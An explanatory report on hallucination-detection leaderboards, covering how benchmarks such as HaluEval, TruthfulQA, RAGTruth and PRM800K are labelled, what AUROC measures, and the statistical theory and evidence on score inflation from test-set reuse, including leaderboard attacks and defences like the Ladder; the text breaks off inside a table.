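# Hallucination detection leaderboards: do rising scores show progress or overfitting to the test?

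## What the leaderboards rank and what their scores mean

Large language models sometimes produce statements that are false or that have no support in the document they are working from. Researchers call both hallucinations. A hallucination detector scores each model output, or each step of a longer argument, by how likely it is to be wrong. A chatbot operator could use these scores to hold back doubtful answers or pass them to a person. Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are shared collections of labeled outputs, and rank them by how well their scores agree with the labels. Benchmarks differ in which of the two kinds of hallucination they count. Several published results are now close to the maximum, both on benchmarks of factual answers and on PRM800K, a collection of mathematical solutions with a label on each step. How meaningful these results are depends first on what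 the benchmark's items are and where their labels came from.

### Two kinds of leaderboard

The better-known hallucination leaderboards rank language models by how often they hallucinate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes the one that the company Vectara has kept since 2023. It uses Vectara's own detector, HHEM, to estimate each model's hallucination rate. Vectara presents the leaderboard as a way for developers and businesses to compare models for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a search has fetched. If HHEM misses a type of mistake that one model makes more often than other models, that model ranks higher than it should.

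This report instead covers rankings of detectors, which are tested on labelled model outputs. Much of this ranking happens in research papers, in tables that compare a new method with older ones, so "leaderboard" here includes those tables. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) groups detectors by what they need from the language model. Black-box detectors use only text. SelfCheckGPT, for instance, draws several answers to the same question and checks whether they support or contradict the main one. Gray-box detectors also use the probabilities that the model gave to its words. White-box detectors use the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text, often through a probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers.

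### What a labelled item looks like

One question in *HaluEval*, a benchmark built by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), is which political party the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 belonged to. The right answer is "Conservative" and the hallucinated answer is "Labour Party". ChatGPT wrote the wrong answer because it was told to, rather than by mistake while trying to answer the question. The team took questions and right answers from an older dataset, HotpotQA, and had ChatGPT write a plausible false answer to each question under two styles of prompting, then choose the more convincing of the two. The benchmark labels the chosen answer as hallucinated and the original as right. HaluEval has 30,000 such items, a third of them question answering and the rest dialogue and summaries. Humans labelled only a separate set of 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses to general queries. Three people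 read each response, and their majority vote found hallucinations in 977.

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions to elicit false answers from models, choosing ones that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. Asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis, but the reference answer is that nothing in particular happens. They judged the models' answers themselves and also trained a small version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to do this. Its verdicts matched the human ones on 80% to 96% of answers, depending on which model and prompt had produced them. An answer such as "no comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false.

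*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a corpus of 17,790 responses from six language models, annotated for hallucinations, which it defines as content that the retrieved text doesn't support. A true detail that is missing from the passages still counts as a hallucination, but it gets an extra tag so that users can treat it differently. In one item, a user wants to know how to prepare for an ultrasound. The retrieved passage recommends weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy for a 3D scan and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's response gave weeks 20 to 32 as the time for the best pictures, and the annotation marks that phrase as an "evident conflict". Two annotators read each response. They agreed on whether it contained a hallucination in 91.8% of cases and on which words were at fault in 78.8%, and a third review dealt with considerable disagreements. *LUMINA*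 (2025), a paper on a detector for retrieval-based systems, reports that the corpus is split into 15,090 training items and 2,700 test items.

TriviaQA, by contrast, contains no model outputs. To test reading comprehension, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected about 95,000 questions and answers written by trivia enthusiasts. A typical question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War, and the answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. To test detectors on TriviaQA, researchers typically put the questions to a language model of their choice and use some rule to decide which of its answers are wrong. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Progress*, report that evaluations often rely on ROUGE, a count of the words that an answer shares with the reference. For OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini,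 to judge the answers.

Papers that report a TriviaQA score therefore use the same questions but usually share no labelled items. According to OpenHalDet's survey of earlier set-ups, semantic entropy, a gray-box method that measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning, was tested on TriviaQA with LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral models. The paper on HaloScope, a white-box method, used LLaMA-2-chat and OPT, and the ICR Probe paper used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Each language model gets different questions wrong and words its answers differently. A table of the three published scores would compare language models and labelling rules as well as detectors. The same is true of TruthfulQA when each paper generates its own answers. Scores on HaluEval and RAGTruth are easier to compare because the downloads include both the outputs and the labels, although later researchers have added labelled Llama3-8B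 responses to RAGTruth's test set.

PRM800K labels the individual steps of a solution rather than the whole answer. In an example from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, which is 14. The model's solution calls the numerator $x$, writes the denominator as $3x-7$, sets $x/(3x-7)=2/5$ and multiplies out to $5x=6x-14$, and a human labeller marks each line. "Positive" means that the step is correct and moves towards the solution, "neutral" means that it is correct and reasonable but makes no progress, and every other step is "negative". Labellers knew the final answer but had no worked solution to follow. For about 95% of the data, they stopped at the first negative step and left the later steps unlabelled. The collection has some 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. For most of these,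 Lightman and colleagues preferred solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that their best automatic checker had rated highly.

### AUROC

Most detector papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{correct}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{wrong}} = s_{\text{correct}})$$

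AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one wrong output and one correct output, in which the detector scores the wrong output higher. Suppose a detector gives three wrong outputs the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct outputs the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs. The wrong outputs at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all three correct ones, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. The detector therefore orders eight of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUROC of about 0.89. A detector that scored at random would get about 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage, here 89%, which looks like an accuracy but doesn't mean that the detector classified 89% of outputs correctly.

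The name AUROC comes from a second way to calculate the same number. A detector's user picks a threshold and flags every output that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold step by step and plotting the share of wrong outputs caught against the share of correct outputs wrongly flagged (the false-positive rate) produces a curve. The area under this curve is again 8/9 in the example. Because AUROC covers all thresholds, it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it. It also doesn't measure how well the detector works at the one threshold a user picks. In the example, catching all three wrong outputs requires a threshold of 0.4, which also flags one correct output in three.

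Counting the pairs in the wrong order makes scores near the top of the scale easier to interpret. An AUROC of 95% means that one pair in 20 is in the wrong order, and 98.55% means about one in 69.

### How high the scores are now

HaluEval looked hard when it came out in 2023. Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether answers in the question-answering part were hallucinated, and it was right 62.59% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and GPT-3 did no better than that.

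The 98.55% figure comes from *MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026). The method feeds a question and a candidate answer through a language model with fixed weights and records summary statistics of the hidden states at up to 32 layers. A neural network condenses these into features, and an ensemble of six standard classifiers turns the features into a score. Part of the paper's comparison table, with AUROC in per cent, shows what a leaderboard in this field looks like.

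| Detector | What it uses | HaluEval, Mistral-7B | HaluEval, LLaMA2-7B | TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | TriviaQA, LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | the model's own verdict on the answer | 49.7 | 46.7 | 48.3 | 42.3 |
| INSIDE | agreement between several answers, measured internally | 76.0 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| SAPLMA | probe on the last layer | 89.4 | 87.0 | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| MIND | probe trained on automatic labels | 94.5 | 86.1 | 84.5 | 79.4 |
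| Neural CDEs | change in hidden states, as a differential equation | 95.4 | 91.4 | 84.1 | 83.7 |
| MultiHaluDet | hidden states across layers, with an ensemble | 98.43 | 98.55 | 98.30 | 98.26 |

On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B, the best earlier method in the full table scores 85.1%. Raising the score to 98.30% cuts the share of misordered pairs from 14.9% to 1.7%, a nearly ninefold reduction in a single paper.

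Alvi and colleagues describe HaluEval's question-answering pairs as human-annotated and drawn from real model outputs, and the OpenHalDet paper also mentions human annotations, but HaluEval's creators say they had ChatGPT write the false answers. For TriviaQA, Alvi and colleagues used the reference answers as correct items and had a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, write the wrong ones. Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B read the answers in both benchmarks but did not write them, so the scores are evidence about detecting errors from other sources. The large lead on TriviaQA also assumes that the older detectors were tested on the same Gemma-written items, since any scores taken from earlier papers would come from different tests. All the scores come from five-fold cross-validation, in which the detector trains on four fifths of the data and is scored on the remaining fifth, in rotation, so it is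 always tested on unseen items that were made the same way as its training items.

Top scores are lower on other benchmarks. In June 2026, Wizwand, a website that indexes published results, listed top AUROCs of 0.98 for TriviaQA, 0.94 for TruthfulQA and 0.91 for RAGTruth. It had two entries for HaluEval, one led by MultiHaluDet and the other by a method with a perfect score of 1. An index like this is useful mainly for finding the original papers, because results listed under one benchmark's name can come from quite different tests.

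Scores are much lower when one team runs all the tests itself. For OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues tested 16 detectors on the same generated answers, with the same labels and training-test split. The best average across their question-answering datasets, which included HaluEval's, was about 82%, and the best RAGTruth score was about 84%. MIND, which scored 94.5% on HaluEval in the table above, averaged between 75% and 78% on question answering, depending on the language model. Several differences between the tests could explain this gap, so it doesn't show that the older figures were inflated. The averages cover up to eight datasets, some of which may be harder. The answers come from newer language models, and GPT-4o-mini's labelling errors would lower even a good detector's score. MultiHaluDet was not among the 16. Still, the results make it hard to argue that hallucination detection in general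 is nearly solved. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar view of retrieval-based benchmarks. It found ample room for improvement on them, and simply asking a language model to judge the output was competitive with using specialised detectors.

### What could lie behind a high score

Ideally, a high score reflects skill, meaning that the detector has learned to recognize a signal that accompanies errors in general and would also find it in untested outputs. Four other factors could produce a high score or make it a poor guide to performance elsewhere, and all four can occur together.

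Adaptive overfitting is score inflation that occurs when researchers choose or adjust methods based on earlier results on the same test set. A team that tries fifty variants and publishes the best has partly selected for luck on those test items. The next team starts from the published variant and tries fifty more. This can happen even if nobody cheats or looks at a single test item.

Faulty labels can lower or raise a detector's score. Random labelling errors lower it, because the detector is marked wrong when it correctly judges a mislabelled item. Systematic errors can raise it if the detector learns to repeat them. For example, when labels are based on word overlap, long correct answers may tend to be labelled wrong, and a detector sensitive to length will then look better than it is.

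A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one benchmark but doesn't indicate errors in general. In the TriviaQA set-up of Alvi and colleagues, the correct answers come from quiz websites and the wrong ones from Gemma-2-2B. Any consistent difference in phrasing between the two sources would also distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a detector could score very highly using phrasing alone. An experiment would be needed to show whether detectors do this.

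Distribution shift is a difference between the data a score is based on and the data a detector is later used on, such as text on another subject, in another language or from another language model. The score is still valid for the original data, but it may not hold for the new data.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, worked out a way to keep some of these apart. Their subject was image recognition, and their method was to build new test sets by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Write $e_{\text{old}}$ for a model's error rate on the old test set, and $e_{\text{new}}$ for its error rate on the new one. Write $E_{\text{old}}$ for its error rate over everything that the old procedure could have produced, and $E_{\text{new}}$ for the same thing under the new procedure. The rise in the error rate is then

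$$e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}} = \underbrace{(E_{\text{old}} - e_{\text{old}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(e_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{new}})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

The equation is always true because the middle terms cancel, and it is useful because it separates the possible causes. The adaptivity gap is how much the old test set overstates a model's accuracy after years of tuning against it, plus the effect of chance in which items landed in that set. The distribution gap is the effect of any differences that remained between the two procedures despite the effort to copy the first. The last term, which Recht and colleagues call the generalization gap, is the effect of chance in drawing the new items. They could limit its size because, with 10,000 test images, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy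 extends at most one percentage point either way.

A drop in AUROC can be split up the same way. Suppose a detector scores 0.98 on an old test set and 0.90 on a fresh one. If its true value were 0.96 under the old data-collection procedure and 0.91 under the new one, 0.02 of the drop would come from adaptivity, 0.05 from the change in the data and 0.01 from chance, but an observer would see only the total of 0.08. Recht and colleagues point out that there is no clear way to separate adaptivity from the change in distribution for a single model. They therefore compared many models from about a decade of research, reasoning that if overfitting were to blame, later models should lose more because they came from more tuning on the same images. They concluded that adaptivity was an unlikely cause of the drops they saw.

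The equation has no separate term for shortcuts or systematic labelling faults. A new version of HaluEval built with the original method would again consist of falsehoods that ChatGPT wrote on request. A detector that relied on telltale features of the old falsehoods would find them in the new ones too and keep its score. A small gap between scores on the old and new test sets is therefore good evidence against heavy overfitting but not against shortcuts, which need a different kind of test.

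## How far repeated use of a test set can inflate a score in theory

Statistical theory gives an upper limit on how much adaptive overfitting from reusing a test set can inflate a score. The limit depends on the number of test items and the number of scores that researchers have seen. It is modest if researchers settle on all their methods before seeing any score, but far higher if they use each score to design the next method.

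### Methods chosen in advance

Suppose a test set has $n$ items, and each of $k$ detectors marks every item as correct or hallucinated. Detector $i$ has accuracy $\hat a_i$ on these items and true accuracy $a_i$ over all items that the same collection procedure could have produced. Accuracy is easier to analyze than AUROC because it averages over separate items, while AUROC averages over pairs that share items.

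For a detector that existed before anyone drew the items, each item is an independent trial. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far luck can push the measured accuracy from the true one:

$$P(|\hat a_i - a_i| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

A leaderboard shows the best of $k$ scores, so the margin has to hold for all of them at once. The union bound takes care of this. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that any of the $k$ scores is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

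$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

which is of order $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. With 1,000 items and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one detector, 7.0 points for 400 and 9.4 points for a million. The number of methods hardly matters, because it enters only through its logarithm. The logarithm itself is unavoidable. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions, proved that no way of estimating the best score has a worst-case error below that order, even for methods fixed in advance.

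### What goes wrong when scores guide later methods

Teams that develop detectors, however, use earlier scores to decide what to try next. The step that uses Hoeffding's inequality then fails, because the inequality requires a method that doesn't depend on the test items, and a team that keeps a variant for its high score has used those items to choose it.

The union bound can still be used if one adds up the chances for every method that the team might have tested, had the scores come out differently, rather than only for the $k$ methods it did test. An accuracy on $n$ items can take $n+1$ values, so $k-1$ earlier scores can come out in $(n+1)^{k-1}$ ways, and each way could lead to a different final method. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses this count. Replacing $k$ with this count turns $\log k$ into roughly $k \log n$, and the margin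 grows to order $\sqrt{k \log n / n}$. For 400 submissions on 1,000 items, the margin is above 100 percentage points, which makes the guarantee useless.

This guarantee is empty, and better mathematics could not tighten it much, because a simple procedure produces inflation of almost this size.

### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt describe a way to climb a leaderboard without looking at the data. In a slightly stronger version, it runs as follows:

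1. Submit $k$ random labelings of the test items, each decided by coin flips.
2. Note the accuracy that the leaderboard reports for each one.
3. Reverse every answer in any labeling that scored below one half, so that 48% becomes 52%.
4. For each item, take the majority vote of the $k$ labelings, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt's own version throws the low-scoring labelings away. Reversing them puts all $k$ to use.

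The resulting accuracy takes a few lines to derive. The measured accuracy of a random labeling is about $\tfrac12 + Z/(2\sqrt n)$, where $Z$ follows the standard normal distribution. Step 3 replaces $Z$ by its absolute value, which averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. After that step, a labeling is right on any given item with probability

$$p = \frac12 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

With 1,000 items $p$ is 51.3%, a tiny advantage that consists entirely of luck. But the votes on any one item are independent, so the advantages add up. The number of correct votes has mean $kp$ and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt k/2$. Its mean therefore lies above the halfway mark by

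$$\frac{k\left(p-\tfrac12\right)}{\sqrt k/2} = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}$$

standard deviations, and the majority is right with probability

$$\text{accuracy on the test set} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For 400 submissions on 1,000 items, this is $\Phi(0.505)$, or about 69%. On fresh items the same procedure is right half the time. Picking the best of the 400 random labelings would have produced only about 55%, so most of the gain comes from combining them. With 1,000 submissions the score reaches 79%. With 400 submissions on 10,000 items it is 56%. As long as $k$ is small compared with $n$, the formula is close to $\tfrac12 + \sqrt{k/n}/\pi$, which is of the same order as the pessimistic bound except for the logarithm.

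Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, since the $k$ labelings are random, so a single adaptive step is enough. Rounding the published scores gives little protection. Blum and Hardt showed that the attack still works if the reported scores are off by up to $1/\sqrt n$, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items. The competition site Kaggle rounded far more finely at the time, to five decimal places. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the attacker's public score, computed on 4,000 of 12,000 labels, kept improving with more submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed at chance.

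The coin-flip attack matters because honest work can have the same structure. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst building a classifier by a common recipe. The data had 10,000 features and randomly assigned labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. She kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both. From these she took the 500 with the strongest training correlations and let them vote. Her classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set. The score was inflated because she had used the held-out data both to check each feature, which looks like good practice, and to score the final classifier. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation would not have solved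 the problem, for the same reason.

A team that builds a detector from hidden states makes similar choices about which layers to read, which statistics to keep and which classifiers to combine. If the team uses test scores to make these choices, it is running a weak form of the attack.

### Leaderboards that reveal less

The attack works because each score reveals a little about the hidden labels. An organizer can therefore defend a leaderboard by releasing less of that information.

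Blum and Hardt proposed an algorithm called the Ladder. It stores the lowest error rate so far and a step size, say one percentage point. For each submission, the algorithm computes the error rate on the hidden labels. If this rate is lower than the stored one by more than the step, the algorithm rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step, then stores and publishes the result. Otherwise it publishes the stored rate again. Suppose the stored rate is 20%. For a submission with an error rate of 19.5%, the algorithm publishes 20%, and the team learns only that it has not improved on the stored rate by more than one point. For a submission with 18.3%, it publishes 18%.

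The proof bounds how much a team could have learned. With a step size of $\eta$, the published value can improve at most about $1/\eta$ times, since error rates lie between 0 and 1. A complete record of the exchange needs only the times and new values of those improvements, which take about $(1/\eta)\log(k/\eta)$ bits. That leaves far fewer possible final methods than $(n+1)^{k-1}$, and the union bound over them gives an error of order $\sqrt{\log(kn)/(\eta n)}$. The algorithm also ignores improvements smaller than $\eta$, which adds an error of $\eta$. The two errors balance when $\eta$ is of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. The total error is then of the same order, so it again depends on the number of submissions, $k$, only through a logarithm.

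This guarantee covers less than the one for methods fixed in advance. It applies only to the best score so far, and a team whose submission falls short never learns its score. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, points out that a competition often needs only to find the best model, which is easier than scoring every model. The guarantee is also weak for small test sets. With 1,000 items and 400 submissions, $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ is about 0.23 before any constants, which would be too loose to help compare detectors that differ by two points.

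The Ladder does better in practice than this figure suggests. An attacker who submits 400 random labelings can expect only six or seven to set a new record, and only those provide useful votes. Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets its own step size by requiring a new submission to beat the old best by one standard error of the difference between the two. Under attack, its published scores were off by no more than one would expect from the luckiest of $k$ random guesses. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, with a few swaps in the top ten. The contest's public scores showed no inflation in the first place, and most of the differences at the top were noise. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the submissions in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader.

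Dwork and colleagues take another route with an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst has full access to a training set but can reach the held-out set only through the algorithm. Each time she asks for a classifier's accuracy, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the accuracy on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold, such as 0.04, plus some random noise.
2. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two figures are close.
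3. If the difference is larger, the classifier has overfitted to the training set. The algorithm returns the held-out accuracy with fresh noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about people without exposing anyone's data. It makes each answer almost equally likely whether or not a particular item is in the held-out set. An analyst who sees only these answers can't learn much about individual items, so she can't tailor a classifier to them. The number of questions can then grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of classifiers found to overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the simulation with 10,000 useless features, Thresholdout reported accuracies within about 0.04 of the truth. When Dwork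 and colleagues gave 20 of the features a weak real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

Both defences work only if an organizer keeps the labels hidden. The HaluEval and RAGTruth downloads include the labels, so any team can compute exact scores as often as it likes.

### Why practice may be milder than the worst case

When researchers replaced well-known image-recognition test sets with new ones, they found much less adaptive overfitting than these formulas allow. There are several proposed explanations, and Mania and colleagues expect the full answer to combine them.

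One explanation is that researchers use little of the feedback they get. Blum and Hardt observe that analysts who check only whether a new method is well above the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. They can see the exact scores but don't act on small differences. Zrnic and Hardt, whose work Mania and colleagues summarize, proved better guarantees for analysts who can't make arbitrary use of scores from far in the past. The majority-vote attacker, by contrast, uses old scores as fully as recent ones. How far this explanation applies to detectors depends on habits that papers rarely document. It doesn't fit a team that adopts a variant for a gain of 0.3 points on the test set, because that team is acting on a small difference.

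A second explanation is that new methods resemble old ones. If two detectors give different answers on only 10 of 1,000 items, their measured accuracies can differ by at most one percentage point, and chance affects both scores about equally. Testing the second detector therefore adds little to the risk of a misleading score. Mania and colleagues measured this similarity among 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 object categories. Across the 2,145 pairs, both models were right or both were wrong on an average of 85% of images, compared with an expected 62% if models with the same accuracies made unrelated mistakes. Models from large automated searches on CIFAR-10, a second image benchmark, were also very similar to one another.

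Mania and colleagues then calculated how many models could share ImageNet's 50,000 test images if every measured accuracy had to be within one point of the truth with 95% probability. For methods fixed in advance, an exact calculation with the plain union bound allows 257,397 models, and accounting for similarity between models allows about four times as many. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how accurate the models are, would allow only about 550. Textbook bounds can therefore understate the number of models allowed by a factor of several hundred, so a large theoretical margin is weak evidence that a real score is inflated. For adaptive choices, they proved that similarity can reduce the error from order $\sqrt{k/n}$ to order $\sqrt{k^{1/2}/n}$ or better, but only if all the methods that an analyst might have tried are similar enough.

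Two probes that read the same hidden states may well make the same mistakes. A probe has less in common with a method that compares several sampled answers. Anyone with the item-by-item results could measure the overlap in mistakes as Mania and colleagues did.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, a 2026 paper on automated research agents, describes a related argument, proposed by Arora and Zhang, based on how much information it takes to specify a method. The method is described to an imagined referee who knows the field but has seen nothing that could have leaked from the test set. If $b$ bits are enough for this description, the method is one of at most $2^b$ candidates, and the union bound applies with $2^b$ in place of $k$. A method that takes 100 bits to describe would have a margin of 2.7 points on 50,000 items, but 19 points on 1,000. The guarantee is therefore strong for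 simple methods on large test sets, but many detector benchmarks are small.

Inflation is also harder to achieve when each item has more possible answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) studies problems with $m$ classes. A random guess is right on only one item in $m$, so the scores of random labelings vary less, and each score reveals less about the labels. The paper proves that the inflation is at most of order $\sqrt{k/(mn)}$, ignoring logarithms, as long as $k$ is below about $n/m$. An attacker therefore needs at least about $m$ times as many submissions to get the same effect. Once $k$ exceeds about $n/m$, each additional correct item takes roughly one submission. On ImageNet, the paper's best attack started from a good model and gained about 3 percentage points with 5,000 submissions.

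Hallucination detection doesn't have this protection, because an item is either hallucinated or not, so $m = 2$ and the attack is most effective. A high starting score can still be inflated because, as Feldman and colleagues point out, $n$ should count only the items that are hard to classify. Suppose a detector is right on 900 of 1,000 items and guesses on the other 100, for an accuracy of 95%. An attacker who knows which 100 are uncertain can use all 400 submissions on them. With $n = 100$, the formula gives 94% accuracy on those items, which raises the total to about 99%. The detector's accuracy on fresh data would still be 95%.

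Inflated scores can also leave a ranking intact if every method gains about the same amount, but they distort it when only one team tunes on the test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites an experiment in which a single model, deliberately tuned this way, reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body. The paper describes the practice as common and suggests that researchers do it because they assume everyone else does too.

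### More than one way to be best

The explanation based on limited feedback assumes that a leaderboard has one winner. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) study leaderboards with many winners. Language-model benchmarks often report a separate score for each of several tasks, and users who care about different tasks will prefer different models. Detector papers do much the same when they give each combination of dataset and language model its own column.

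In their set-up, a benchmark has $d$ criteria. Developers submit $k$ models one after another, and users may ask for the best score so far under any weighting of the criteria. Allouah and Duchi calculated how many test items it takes to answer all these requests accurately, for a fixed margin of error:

$$n \text{ is of order } \begin{cases} \log k & \text{for any fixed number of criteria } d \\ \sqrt{k} & \text{once } d \ge C \log k \end{cases}$$

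where $C$ is a constant. In the first case, reuse costs about as little as it would with methods fixed in advance, although the constant depends on $d$. In the second, it costs as much as giving every submission an accurate score of its own. Between the two, the cost rises exponentially with the number of criteria. The figure is $\sqrt k$ and not $k$ because the organizer may use the best available defence, including added noise. With exact scores, the majority-vote attack forces $n$ to grow in proportion to $k$.

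An example from the paper shows why extra criteria matter. Three models have error rates of 0.1 and 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and 0.9 and 0.1 on two tasks. With equal weights they average 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so the second sets a record, and a Ladder with a single score would reveal nothing about the third. But the third is the best so far for a user who cares only about the second task, and the leaderboard has to report that. The frontier capacity, as Allouah and Duchi call it, is the greatest number of models that can take the lead in turn, each by a clear margin under some weighting. It can grow exponentially with $d$, and every new leader reveals some information about the test set. In a simulation with 4,096 submissions, 36 criteria were enough to expose every lucky fluctuation to the attacker. Hiding the scores and naming only the winner doesn't remove the $\sqrt k$ penalty. Restricting users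 to one criterion at a time does help, because then $d$ has to be of order $k$ before the penalty gets that large.

They also attacked saved results from four real benchmarks. For each, they picked two language models with complementary mistakes and built thousands of "routers", each of which sends every question to one of the two models at random. They submitted the routers under two kinds of restricted feedback. With a single score, the leaderboard reported only new records in the overall average. With several criteria, it reported a router's task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. A final router then followed the majority vote of the routers that the feedback singled out. A "false winner" is a final router that beats all the genuine models on the reused items but not on held-out ones. The table gives the share of 250 trials that produced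 a false winner.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Genuine models | Submissions | False winners, several criteria | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 68 | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 33 | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 14 | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 7 | 32,768 | 100% | 61.2% |
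| Average | | | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router came first on the held-out items in any trial. The amount of feedback explains much of the difference between using several criteria and using a single score. On HELM Lite, the attacker learned the task scores of almost 13,000 routers on average with several criteria, and practically none with a single score. The HELM Capabilities result is the most informative, because a false winner there had to beat 68 genuine models, compared with seven on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Requiring a clear margin, as the Ladder does, helped less with several criteria. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a percentage point reduced the false-winner rate to 8.4% with a single score but only to 66.8% with several criteria.

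The single-score column is also concerning, because nearly half of the attacks produced a false winner even when the leaderboard published only new records. These attacks used thousands of submissions on fairly small test sets, and two models chosen to make the attack work.

Allouah and Duchi establish a vulnerability but leave open how often normal model development is affected by it. Real developers don't submit random routers, and the methods they do submit may take the lead in far fewer ways than is mathematically possible. To find out, they write, one would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and check whether the gains persist on fresh samples from the same population.

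## What happened when reused test sets were replaced

Researchers can measure how much reuse has inflated a benchmark's scores by collecting new test items and running existing methods on them. Teams have done this for images, handwriting, competition data, reading comprehension and school mathematics. Scores often fell, sometimes by more than ten points, but the methods' ranking mostly stayed the same. Differences between the old and new items explained much of the fall. The results for language models are more mixed.

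### Image recognition

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet after both had been in heavy use for almost a decade. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the collection that had supplied the originals, and two of the team did the labelling that students had done the first time. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and had crowd workers check them using instructions modelled on the original ones. They then tested models ranging from methods that predate deep learning to the best models of 2018.

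Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. With accuracy $a$ in per cent, straight lines fit the results closely:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } a_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,a_{\text{old}} - 72.7 \qquad\quad \text{ImageNet: } a_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,a_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

By the first formula, a model that scored 90% on the old CIFAR-10 images would score about 79% on the new ones, and a model that scored 95% would score about 88%. So a 5-point gain on the old test set corresponds to an 8.5-point gain on the new one.

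Adaptive overfitting should produce the opposite pattern, a slope below 1, because any gains later models made by tuning on the old images would shrink or vanish on the new ones.

The slopes are weaker evidence than they look, though, because scores near 100% have little room to fall. Recht and colleagues got a better fit by converting each accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near its ends. In their simple model of why this works, each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, and making all the images harder by the same amount lowers every converted score equally. The last column of this table applies the conversion to some of their results.

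| Test set | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
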